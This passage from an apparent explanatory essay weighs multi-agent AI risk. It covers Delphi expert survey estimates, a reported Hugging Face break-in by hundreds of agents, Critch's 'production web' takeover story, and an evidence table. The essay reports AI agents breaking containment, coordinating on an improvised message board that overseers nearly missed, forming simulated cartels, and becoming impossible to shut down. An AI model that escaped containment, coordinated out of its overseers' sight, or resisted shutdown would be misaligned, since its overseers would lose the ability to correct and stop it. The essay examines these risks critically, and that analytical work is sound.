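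Multi-agent risks did not rank among the top five for severity, so their average score was no higher than that of false information, which ranked fifth with 3.44 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, one of three risks tied for first, scored only slightly higher, at 3.49. Multi-agent risks were also not among the five risks that experts most often named as one of their three greatest concerns.

The experts answered once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks but above 10% for only five. Multi-agent risks were not among the five, so their estimate was between 5% and 10%. The estimate was 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human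 ones, so the panel did not place multi-agent risks far below misalignment.

These numbers are high for events that would kill a million people or cost $100 billion within five years, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Manheim and Sourbut are among the paper's co-authors, many of whom sat on the panel.

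The $100 billion threshold is also a problem because it is unclear whether temporary losses count. SIPRI's researchers put the cost of the 2010 flash crash at about $1 trillion, ten times the threshold, but prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. An expert who counted such a crash as a catastrophe would give a much higher probability than one who counted only lasting losses.

The survey also cannot show whether the risk is distinct, because the questionnaire had already separated that risk from others. One expert objected that multi-agent systems were "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. Suppose agents from several companies pass on a stolen password until someone uses it to shut down a power grid. An expert could count this as a cyberattack, a multi-agent failure or both. If most chose "cyberattack", the rating for multi-agent risks would be low even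 if interaction between agents had been essential to the harm.

The panel gave its last answers eight months before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) connected those answers to the break-in, which it described as "an OpenAI model breaking containment", but METR counted about 700 participants. If news reports describe the actions of hundreds of agents as the escape of one, readers will naturally conclude that the danger lies in single systems.

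### One powerful system or many ordinary ones

Many researchers worry most about a single very capable system with a harmful goal, which could plan for years, hide its intentions and overcome obstacles. A feedback loop between trading systems doesn't plan, hide or adapt in this way. It stops when traders run out of money or an exchange halts the market, and nothing in the loop tries to restart it. Judged by the worst possible outcome, the single system therefore seems more dangerous on present evidence.

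The comparison is less clear for the next few years. One expert in the Delphi study expected many narrow agents with smaller faults to do economic and social damage sooner than one superintelligent system would. Another worried less about the first superintelligent system than about large numbers of agents that coordinate faster than people can follow. The two dangers may also occur together, since a misaligned model that is easy to copy would probably run as many copies. If thousands of copies cooperate, whether anyone can stop them matters more than whether they count as one system or a group.

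Andrew Critch and David Krueger gave an early account of how groups of AI systems could cause extreme harm in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They call an AI technology "prepotent" if its use would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way humanity could not stop. Most such changes would be deadly, because people can live only within a narrow range of temperatures and need clean air and water. Critch and Krueger argue that getting one system to serve one person would leave open what happens when many systems serve many people.

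In 2021 Critch turned this into a story he called the production web. Companies adopt AI software that manages staff and makes business decisions, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can mine, build and manufacture without human workers. They sell people excellent goods at low prices, so courts and regulators find no harm to act on. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

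The story depends on a series of steps, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Competition pushes companies to automate decisions | Good for narrow tasks such as setting petrol prices. In simulations, agents also run small businesses. |
| Automated companies trade mostly with one another | Very limited. High-frequency traders did so for 14 seconds in 2010. |
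| People lose track of what the systems are doing | Some. OpenAI's staff found an improvised message board and let the test continue, and METR needed AI agents to read the transcripts. |
| The companies pursue goals that harm people | Some, from simulated cartels and from teams of agents that wrote less ethical business plans than single agents did. |
| Nobody can stop them | None. People or automatic safeguards stopped every incident that got out of hand. |
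| They destroy what people need to live | None beyond an analogy with simulated fisheries, where agents used up a resource they depended on. |

The story can be no more likely than its least likely step. It also requires an explanation of why the companies' owners, who also need air and water, would let this happen. If each company's software did what its owners wanted, they could tell it to stop. One answer is that the software no longer does what they want, and Critch's story does describe the software's real objectives as opaque. The catastrophe would then be partly a failure of single-system alignment.

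The other answer is that every owner wants all the companies to stop, but none gains by stopping alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it can arise without misaligned software. But the owners would have a very strong reason to ask for a law binding them all, so governments would have to fail as well. The Delphi panel thought such failures plausible but avoidable. It put the chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers and states at 16.6% if everyone carried on as usual and 7% with pragmatic efforts to reduce it.

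The risk therefore depends largely on whether people would still have the power to insist. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument by Jan Kulveit and others that ordinary people have influence partly because economies and states need their work, judgement and consent. Workers can strike and customers can shop elsewhere. If AI systems replaced people in most of these roles, such threats would lose their force even if no system tried to weaken them. This helps explain how automated companies could become unstoppable, but it is still an argument about the future.

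Stopping the agents has caused little disruption so far. The Chicago exchange could halt trading for five seconds, and Hugging Face could lock out its intruders within days, because hardly anyone needed those programs to keep running. One of the Delphi experts feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not "just turn it off" when something went wrong. A company can test how much it depends on its agents by switching them off for a day and seeing what stops working.
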